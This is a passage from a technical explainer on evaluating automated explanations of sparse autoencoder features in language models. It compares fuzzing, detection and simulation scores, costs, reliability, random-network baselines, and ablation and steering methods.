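| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The last two rows are other methods from the same paper. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation. Surprisal scoring measures whether a language model predicts a text better when given the explanation first. Both methods score the text as a whole, which is consistent with their closer agreement with detection.

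Fuzzing agrees well with both detection and simulation, although these two agree much less with each other. This is expected, because in fuzzing the scorer sees whole texts but is also directed to particular tokens. In 2024, however, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of fuzzing and detection. For explanations written from randomly sampled examples, it found no correlation between fuzzing and detection. The change in the wrong markings probably explains part of the later agreement, because in both fuzzing and detection the scorer must now reject texts that don't activate the feature. The subject model and the autoencoder also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

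Fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human ratings was the highest of the five, which supports using it as a cheap substitute for human judgement. But the raters judged how well an explanation fits a given text, so they could still rate an overly broad explanation highly. Fuzzing with random wrong markings also tends to miss this fault, so some of the agreement may come from both missing it.

Agreement with people can be higher when the model and the people do the same task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (July 2025), a scorer has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a feature from four that do, without seeing an explanation of the feature. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with that of the human scorers, who were the two researchers who ran the study. The task tests whether a feature has a recognisable pattern,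 but not whether a particular explanation describes that pattern correctly.

### What scoring costs

Low cost was a large part of the case for fuzzing. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
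| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation gets the scorer's predictions for a whole text in one pass. It needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of leading closed models don't release. A researcher without a local model must therefore use the token-by-token form, which costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing with the same scorer. The difference in cost may be larger in practice. Simulation scores are higher with Claude than with Llama 70B, but fuzzing scores are about the same, so fuzzing can use Llama, the cheaper model, with little loss.

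These are old prices for old models, and the ratios are likely to stay accurate longer than the dollar amounts. Fuzzing is cheap only compared with simulation. At these rates, fuzzing a million features on 100 texts each costs $6,760, compared with the $200 figure Paulo and colleagues gave for writing the explanations. Scoring costs more because it needs many prompts per feature, while writing an explanation needs only one.

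EleutherAI's 2024 estimate of $125 to score a million features with GPT-4o mini covers only one prompt of five texts per feature. A full test with 70 texts per feature would take 14 prompts per feature and cost about $1,750 in total. On one graphics card, scoring five texts took about 4 seconds with fuzzing or detection and 74 seconds with simulation, although part of the simulation time came from software that forced the output into a fixed format.

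### What counts as a good score

A fuzzing score of 0.76 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Paulo and colleagues used two baselines. Unrelated explanations had a median score of 0.51. Running the whole pipeline on an autoencoder with random, untrained weights gave a median of 0.55. The random autoencoder's features still activate on some texts, and an explainer can sometimes find a weak pattern in them, but training accounts for most of the difference between 0.5 and 0.76.

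| What the explanations describe | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

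Neurons did much worse than autoencoder features, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. For Llama, neurons did no better than the random autoencoder. These results don't refute the recent argument that neurons are already clean, because they predate it and rely on explanations and scorers from 2024. Tests that randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder give less reassuring results for automatic scores.

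Later work has produced similar numbers. The median fuzzing score in Andrylie and colleagues' study was 0.76, and the detection score was 0.75. Such scores do not guarantee that an explanation mentions the property researchers care about. Andrylie and colleagues selected two of their features because they are active almost only in English, but neither explanation mentions English. One describes fragments of conversation and narrative with many pronouns and filler words, and the other describes numbers, dates and punctuation in factual writing.

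In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, explanations from delphi scored 84%, those from an AI agent that ran its own experiments scored 82%, and those from human interpretability experts scored 58%. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that a human author did as well as the models. The difference may be because the experts in the newer comparison could test prompts and steer the feature before writing. Some may have described what the feature does to the output, which fuzzing and detection don't reward. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* takes the result as weak evidence that the features now limit the scores, rather than the method of explaining them.

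A score can also be high because the correct answers can be guessed without the explanation. In the runs stored on Neuronpedia for an autoencoder of GPT-2 small, each activating text is a window of 17 tokens cut around the strongest activation, which is therefore usually on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that accepts a text if its ninth token is marked, whatever the words or the explanation. Over 500 random features, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

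The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the wrong marks in fact fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, no longer clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on their positions.

Chen also derives the best score that any such rule can reach. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the marks in correctly and wrongly marked texts, meaning the largest difference in how often any pattern of marks occurs in the two groups. Then

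$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}(1 + \delta)$$

If the ninth token is marked in 98% of the correct texts and 2% of the wrong ones, $\delta$ is at least 0.96, and a rule that checks only that token scores 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, $\delta$ is zero and every rule of this kind scores exactly 0.5. Chen works out how to construct such wrong markings but has not built them.

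The language models may not have used the shortcut. In the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer, they seldom followed it. Paulo and colleagues' first baseline also suggests that their own pipeline wasn't affected. A scorer that relied on the position of the marks would have done well with any explanation, but theirs scored 0.51 with unrelated explanations. Anyone using a different pipeline can run the same check by shuffling the explanations between features.

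*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines whether features keep their scores when someone repeats the test. The study changed one part of the process at a time for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score exactly, and the paper calls anything below 0.5 poor.

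Fuzzing had poor reliability in every condition. When the researchers only reworded the explanations, its reliability was 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. With a new random sample of activating texts, fuzzing reached 0.35 and 0.16, better than detection's 0.18 and 0.07. They conclude that fuzzing shouldn't be used alone.

Their version scores predictions about individual tokens by the area under a curve, while the usual version scores predictions about whole texts by balanced accuracy. The intraclass correlation also falls when features have similar scores, even if each score moves only a little. The exact values may therefore not apply to delphi. But average scores stayed fairly stable in most conditions while the order of individual features changed, so a median over hundreds of features is more trustworthy than a ranking of them. Someone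 who picks the ten highest-scoring features for closer study should score them again on a new sample of texts, with the explanations reworded.

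## When does a high fuzzing score mislead?

An explanation that predicts far too many activations can still score well, because few of the random texts in a fuzzing test fit the explanation without activating the feature. The scorer may also have a weakness that a high score doesn't reveal, or the feature may be so simple that an untrained language model would have a similar one.

### Near misses are rare in random text

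Suppose a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and a scorer given its explanation accepts 90% of the activating texts and 1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.945. But out of a million texts, the scorer would accept 900 that activate the feature and 9,990 that don't, so only 8% of its predicted activations would be right. In a test with 100 non-activating texts, it would wrongly accept about one. If it wrongly accepted only 0.1% of non-activating texts, the test would usually contain no such errors, yet more than half of its predicted activations across the million texts would still be wrong.

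EleutherAI warned in 2024 that this problem grows with the autoencoder, because features in larger dictionaries are rarer and more specific. It proposed looking for counterexamples among features that resemble the one under test. Two features count as neighbours if their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_f, d_g) = \frac{d_f \cdot d_g}{\lVert d_f \rVert\,\lVert d_g \rVert}$$

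The value is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The proposal relies on autoencoders' tendency to split one concept across several features, which may then have similar directions. Suppose the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has a neighbour that is active on "stop" as a noun. "We waited at the bus stop" would activate the neighbour but not the feature, so it would be a hard negative for the explanation "the word 'stop'". If every wrong marking were on "stop" in texts like this, a scorer given this explanation would accept them all, and the explanation would score 0.5 instead of nearly 1.

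The researcher has to check the activations of both features, because neighbours may be active in the same text. Treating a sentence that activates both as a counterexample would penalise a correct explanation. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this overlap and put its results in an appendix. Decoder similarity is also an indirect guide, because it compares what two features add to the model's activity, not the texts that activate them.

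The intruder test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes a similar but smaller change by choosing the odd text out from texts that activate some other feature. But the paper's autoencoders allow 32 active features at every token, so almost any text would meet this condition.

A score on hard negatives alone can mislead too. A result of 0.5 would make the description "the word 'stop'" look worthless, although it correctly rules out nearly all text. Reporting this score next to the usual one is better. Lamsiyah and colleagues also consider a description better supported if it separates the feature from similar ones.

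### When the scorer overlooks wrong marks

EleutherAI's 2024 scorer failed to reject most wrong markings in texts on the right topic. The failure was easy to see in that test because a scorer that accepts 95% of correct markings but rejects only 10% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The 2025 test can hide the same failure because it puts its wrong marks in unrelated texts. A scorer that ignores the marks and checks only the topic might score 0.9 or higher, and that score would be no evidence that the explanation picks out the right tokens.

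It is hard to tell whether later scorers do better. Paulo and colleagues reported a median score of 0.76, so for the median feature their scorer must have rejected at least 52% of the wrong markings, even if it accepted every correct one. It also used the marks in at least some cases, since the explanation about linking verbs scored 0.90 with them and 0.43 without. But neither result shows how often it would reject a wrong mark in a text on the right topic.

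The intruder test gives indirect evidence of the scorer's ability. It also uses highlighted tokens, but the evaluator sees no explanation. Llama 3.1 8B found the odd text only 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy across features had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with human accuracy. For the four larger or stronger models, the correlation ranged from 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small scorer is therefore a poor choice. Current models are much stronger than any of these and may well manage the 2024 task.

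A researcher can check a scorer with features that are active on a single known word. The correct explanation for such a feature is certain, so any wrong mark the scorer accepts is the scorer's error. Moving the marks to other words in an activating text then shows whether the scorer uses the marks at all.

### Texts that fit but don't activate the feature

Better wording can correct an explanation that is too broad, but sometimes the problem is the feature itself. A feature may activate only on harmful requests but miss most of them, which makes it unreliable for flagging such requests. The explanation "harmful requests" can still score highly, because it fits every activating text and random texts contain few harmful requests that could count against it.

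EleutherAI's generation scoring can expose a misleading fuzzing score. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten texts that ought to activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features this way, and a significant fraction of them did not lead to activating texts. A low score may mean that the model wrote poor examples, that the explanation omits a necessary context, or that the feature is unreliable. A high score can also mislead, because the model might write ten sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

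Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test features without using explanations. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature, including the ten with the highest activations, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated explanation to the prompt lowered this fraction. After inspecting samples, they suspect that the explanations were sometimes too general.

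They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that activated too rarely to supply 15 excerpts, and those that often stopped activating when the excerpts were shortened to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features, among which simple features are probably overrepresented. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

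With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 features may have scored 0.5 or less by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the ten texts were independent, about 44 would still score that low. But fewer than one would score 0.2 or less, so chance can't account for the 23 that did. Those 23 are under 2% of the features with high interpretability scores. The interpretability scores came from SAEBench, a standard set of autoencoder tests, and not from fuzzing, so the proportion might differ for features with high fuzzing scores.

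Some generated texts may also fail to activate a feature because the writing model produced only a superficial match to the feature's real examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 generated texts that had failed to activate high-scoring features, mixed with real activating texts and texts written for other features. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts.

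One known cause is absorption, which leaves a general feature at zero where a specialised one is active. This would also fit their finding that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get wider. A wider autoencoder has more room for specialised features that keep general ones from activating. The remedy is to measure sensitivity separately, because the interpretability score correlates with it only weakly (0.24).

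### One explanation for many features

Even an accurate explanation may not identify its feature, because it may fit many others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which human experts had labelled for an earlier study of circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

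McCann also measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If $N$ features carry labels, and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, the label gives

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and these labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

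These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. All 15 of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the experts had labelled many features from the same small area. Many of the matches are also between different layers or between the two models, where repeated concepts are expected. But the problem does occur within a single layer, as all ten features labelled "she" come from the same layer and component.

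McCann did not examine labels written by language models but expects them to collide at least as often as human labels do. That isn't obvious, because the human labels average three words while EleutherAI's explainer wrote about 30 tokens per feature. Exact matches should be much rarer among the longer labels. Two long explanations can still mean nearly the same thing, but a count of identical labels would miss such pairs.

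A high fuzzing score doesn't show that an explanation distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because fuzzing tests one feature at a time. If two features have the same explanation and are active on the same tokens, they get the same score, apart from noise. If they are active on different tokens, the shared explanation must be incomplete for at least one of them. The experts' notes suggest that such incomplete explanations were common. Some features labelled "plural nouns" were active mainly in algebra, others in scientific writing, and others in several languages. "Plural nouns in algebra" would have been a better label for the algebra features, but random texts would rarely show the difference between the two labels.

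McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, compares a feature $f$ directly with $k$ similar features. It picks the features whose activating texts overlap most with those of $f$, which avoids the indirectness of decoder directions. For each similar feature $g$, it takes a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. The scorer reads the explanation of $f$ and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates the feature:

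$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test needs 64 judgements per feature, compared with 200 in a standard fuzzing test. McCann describes the procedure but reports no results from it.

A less compute-intensive alternative in the same paper divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is too crude to be useful, because a perfectly accurate "plural nouns" label shared by 101 features could never score above 1/101, while changing one word would restore the full score without making the label more informative.

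### Explainable features in random networks

Researchers usually take a high average score as a sign that the autoencoder has found something the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing what Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters had learned and checking whether the score fell. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained new autoencoders on the activity of the randomised models, and ran the usual pipeline on 100 features from each.

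In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automatic scores separate trained from random one-layer models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

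The last control suggests a cause. In a randomised model, each token still has the same starting vector wherever it occurs, and the residual stream carries that vector forward while the layers add to it. The activations therefore contain a recognisable pattern for the word "papers", even though the model has learned nothing about papers. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and the explainer can describe the feature correctly.

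A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder may still recover them. Real layers are not purely linear, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that a random two-layer network can make its input look sparser. They did not establish whether the preserved structure or the added sparsity matters more in language models.

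Many of the resulting features respond to a particular string of letters. One feature in a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". Another was active on "lat" in the web address of the Los Angeles Times and in the surname Dovlatov. An explanation that names the token can be completely right about when such a feature is active, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned an abstract concept.

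Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads to others. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Trained models also had some features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, as one would expect of a concept with many wordings. A feature that is active on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, so entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly, but high entropy together with a high fuzzing score is more informative than either alone.

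In 2024, EleutherAI used a simpler filter, which put a feature's activating token among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still activated. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 did, so features that ignore context are common in trained models too.

These results are consistent with the median fuzzing score of only 0.55 that Paulo and colleagues found for a random autoencoder, because they used a trained language model, while Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random one. The directions in an untrained autoencoder are arbitrary, and most mix many tokens and topics. Training the autoencoder can align its directions with particular tokens, even when the language model is random. The low baseline therefore shows that training the autoencoder affects the score, but not that training the language model does.

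Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only parts of the autoencoder and trained the rest on layer 12 of the trained Gemma 2 2B. They used a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. When they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, the mean score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. When they instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

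| What is random | What is trained | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole autoencoder | Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing | Median 0.55, against 0.76 for the trained autoencoder |
| The language model | The autoencoder | Fuzzing | Overlaps with the trained model in Pythia 6.9B |
| Token vectors, new at every occurrence | The other weights of the Pythia model, and the autoencoder | Fuzzing | Near chance |
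| Decoder directions, held near their random start | Gemma 2 2B and the encoder | Detection | Mean 0.88, against 0.90 when fully trained |
| Encoder directions | Gemma 2 2B and the decoder | Detection | About 30% of features above 0.7 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores don't show that features are meaningful. Their result with a fixed decoder is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because detection and fuzzing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. When they held the encoder fixed, the scores fell sharply, in line with the result for a fully random autoencoder.

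The limit on the decoder also leaves a good deal of room. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

satisfies the limit, and its cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a feature being able to match a given direction exactly is practically zero, but a feature can align with it partly and still be useful.

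Both groups recommend randomised baselines as a routine check, and neither claims that autoencoders find nothing real. A claim that the autoencoder's training produced the score needs a baseline with a randomised autoencoder, while a claim that the features reflect what the language model learned needs one with a randomised language model.

### Inputs written to break an explanation

All these tests use ordinary text, either from a dataset or written by a model. An adversarial test instead searches for a small change to the text that switches the feature on or off without changing whether the text has the property the explanation describes. Such changes can exist because a feature becomes active when a weighted sum of the model's activations crosses a threshold, and rewording a sentence can move the sum across that threshold without changing the sentence's meaning.

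Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) on the adversarial robustness of sparse autoencoder concepts as a way to test the limits of a description. Korznikov and colleagues cite it among the evidence that features fail to generalise when inputs change.

A fair test must keep fixed whatever the explanation says matters. Replacing "stop" with "halt" should switch the feature off if the explanation is "the word 'stop'", so a loss of activation supports that explanation. The same loss counts against the explanation "requests to stop doing something". Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish grammatical features, which should survive suitable changes of vocabulary, from lexical ones, which need not.

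One successful attack shows that an explanation has exceptions, but not that they are common. Fuzzing estimates how well the explanation works on average over sampled texts, which may be enough for browsing a dictionary. Exceptions matter more when a feature is used to monitor what users ask a model to do, because a user who wants to avoid detection can look for them.

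## How do ablation and steering show whether the model uses a feature?

Ablation and steering test whether the subject model uses a feature, which fuzzing can't show. Ablation removes the feature's contribution while the model runs, and steering increases that contribution or holds it at a chosen level. Neither test needs a written explanation, so researchers can run both on a feature that nobody has managed to describe.

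### Removing one feature

An ablation starts from the activity vector $x$ at one token, in the layer where the autoencoder works:

1. Encode $x$ to get the activations $a$, decode them to get $\hat{x}$, and store the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Set $a_i$ to zero and keep all the other activations.
3. Decode again. The decoder is a weighted sum, so the result is $\hat{x} - a_i d_i$.
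4. Add the stored error back.
5. Put the result in place of $x$ and let the later layers run.

The later layers therefore receive

$$x' = (\hat{x} - a_i d_i) + e = x - a_i d_i$$

Ablating a feature amounts to subtracting its activation times its decoder direction. Paulo and colleagues describe the steps one by one, while *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the subtraction directly and sums it over all the features in a set.

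The fourth step matters because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the model's preference for one answer over another, and the reconstruction error adds 0.6. Without the fourth step, ablating the feature lowers the preference by 2.6, of which 0.6 comes from the reconstruction error. Ablating an inactive feature, which contributes nothing, would also appear to lower the preference by 0.6.

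Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the error out of both runs. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, run the model once on $\hat{x}$ and once on $\hat{x} - a_i d_i$, so the runs differ only in the feature. But the baseline is then no longer the original model. Later layers are not linear, so removing the feature from $\hat{x}$ can have a different effect from removing it from $x$.

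Researchers also have to choose the tokens at which to edit the feature. A feature may be active on "delicious" in the middle of a review and affect the verdict because the model uses that word when processing later tokens. Ablating the feature only at the last token would miss this effect, while ablating it at every token would capture it along with any other effects the feature has.

### From activity to output

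A toy example shows how an ablation changes an answer. It ignores the later layers and the rescaling (normalisation) that models apply to their activity. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers. It gives each one a logit, a score that it later converts into a probability, and the first answer leads by a gap of $L$. If these are the only two options, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

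Suppose the gap is 3, which gives the first answer a probability of 95%. A feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the gap. Ablating the feature cuts the gap to $3 - 4 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the probability falls to 73%. The first answer is still more likely, so a test that only counted correct answers would show no effect.

In a real model, later layers may partly make up for the loss, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. If they restore 1.2 of the missing 2, the gap is 2.2 and the probability falls only to 90%. An ablation therefore measures the effect that remains after the rest of the model has responded, which can be much smaller than the feature's direct contribution.

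The change in probability also depends on the initial logit gap. With an initial gap of 6, removing the same feature would lower the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Logit gaps are therefore easier to compare across prompts than probabilities.

The effect can also change in kind from one prompt to the next. An ablation always subtracts along the same direction $d_i$, but later layers may turn this into quite different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded the change in the logits of all possible next tokens, $\Delta_c$ for context $c$. They measured consistency by the average cosine similarity between pairs of these changes:

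$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature has about the same effect everywhere. In three autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, few features had values near 1. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in often had effects confined to several directions. Features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as we would expect if the feature helps produce a different word each time. The average change in any one word's logit could then be close to zero even if the model needs the feature in every prompt.

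### Zero, mean and resampled values

The simplest form of ablation sets an activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning for a language model component's output. Mean ablation instead uses the average value over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses the value from another text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions.

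The toy example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the reference texts are film reviews, and the feature's activation is 4 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

| Activation after the edit | Logit gap | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no edit) | 3 | 95% |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 73% |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 2 | 88% |
| 4 or 0, equally often (resample ablation) | 3 or 1 | 84% on average |

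Mean ablation gives the feature a value that it never has in these reviews. Resampling uses only real values and averages their effects, which is why *The Hydra Effect* calls it probably the most principled option. Both remove less information than zero ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete information that varies across the reference texts but preserve what is constant. This helps a researcher who wants to know how a model tells good reviews from bad ones, rather than how it recognises that a text is a review.

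Zero is a more natural value for an autoencoder feature than for a whole component, because the feature is already zero on almost every token. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, with an average activation of 4 when active, its mean over all tokens is 0.004, so zero and mean ablation are practically the same. They differ on narrow sets of text where the feature is common. For example, if a feature is active in every film review, zero is an unusual value for it in a film review.

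Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, which is also a sensible check for features when the reference texts are narrow.

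### Adding, clamping and matching strength

Researchers steer a feature in one of two ways. They can add a fixed amount $\alpha$ to its activation, or clamp it, which means holding the activation at a chosen value $c$. In terms of the activity vector, these are

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x + (c - a_i)\,d_i$$

Zero ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. In the toy example, adding 4 makes the same edit on every prompt, so the gap always rises by 2. Clamping to 4 gives the feature the same activation on every prompt, so the gap rises by 2 where the feature was inactive and doesn't change where the activation was already 4.

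Unlike ablation, steering also requires choosing a strength. In a 2024 study, Anthropic found a range in which steering changed the model's behaviour without harming its other abilities. Beyond that range, those abilities declined, in some cases until the model was unusable. An effect seen at one strength may therefore disappear at a lower one, or give way to a general loss of ability at a higher one.

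Equal values of $\alpha$ don't give equally strong interventions, because activations have no common scale and some directions affect the output more than others. A strong enough intervention on almost any feature also produces an effect that is easy to describe, since the model ends up writing the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength, which they define by the effect on the output:

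$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $p$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, and $p_I$ is its distribution under the intervention. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the toy example, the fall from 95% to 73% gives a KL divergence of 0.17, and the fall to 90% gives 0.02.

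To reach a target divergence, Paulo and colleagues use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values of $\alpha$. Suppose the target is 0.17, and a feature that favours the second answer narrows the gap of 3 by 0.5 per unit. The search starts with a range from 0 to 10 and tries the middle:

| Amount added | KL divergence | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | Too strong, so try between 0 and 5 |
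| 2.5 | 0.05 | Too weak, so try between 2.5 and 5 |
| 3.75 | 0.14 | Too weak, so try between 3.75 and 5 |
| 4.375 | 0.21 | Too strong, so try between 3.75 and 4.375 |
| 4.06 | 0.18 | Within 10% of the target, so stop |

Paulo and colleagues also stop the search once the divergence, averaged over 30 prompts for each feature, is within 10% of the target. The search sometimes misses by more because the divergence doesn't always rise steadily with $\alpha$, so they report the divergence they observed.

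Matching features by KL divergence makes their effects on the output equal in size, but not necessarily in relevance. One feature could reach a KL divergence of 0.17 by switching the verdict on a film, and another by changing the punctuation. The formula also weights each token by its original probability, so it gives little weight to a rare word that becomes much more likely. If a word's probability rises from 0.1% to 5% and all the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.05, though a reader might well notice the difference.

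### What the model needs and what suffices

If ablating a feature changes the output, the model needed the feature to produce its original output on those inputs. It may not need the feature on other inputs, and the feature may not be enough to produce the output alone. If steering a feature changes the output, the feature is enough to produce that change at that steering strength, given the rest of the prompt. The unedited model may still produce the same behaviour without using the feature.

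An effect from steering a feature doesn't imply an effect from ablating it, or the reverse. If a feature is inactive on a prompt, the model doesn't use it there and ablating it changes nothing, but adding 8 to its activation could still move the logit gap by 4. For the opposite case, suppose an output equals the smaller of two activations, $\min(a_1, a_2)$, and both are 1. Ablating either feature brings the output to 0, so the model needs both. But on a prompt where both are 0, raising only one of them leaves the output at 0.

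The feature's own activation on the text determines the size of an ablation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, chose ablation because it "has no strength to tune". Steering can push a feature far beyond its activations in ordinary text, so a strong steering effect may be weak evidence of what the model normally does. If an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the feature, because later layers may compensate or a second feature may carry part of the same concept.

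How well a feature predicts a behaviour is also a poor guide to how well it steers the model. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that choose features by comparing activations on texts with and without a target behaviour. They combined the 50 highest-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150, and repeated the draw 32 times on Gemma 2 2B. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did. Using more features didn't reliably improve steering and sometimes made it worse. Because these results are for sets of features, they don't show which individual features were ineffective.

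### Comparing with other features

Almost any edit to a model's activations can change its output slightly. A drop in performance is evidence about a particular feature only if similar edits to other features cause a smaller drop, so researchers ablate random features for comparison.

Hoang and colleagues tested sets of features that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They ablated each whole set at the last token of the prompt and added the reconstruction error back. For each set, they also ran 20 control ablations, each on the same number of other features with similar activation frequency and strength. The table shows the results for one of their three autoencoders, a TopK design that keeps only the largest activations at each token.

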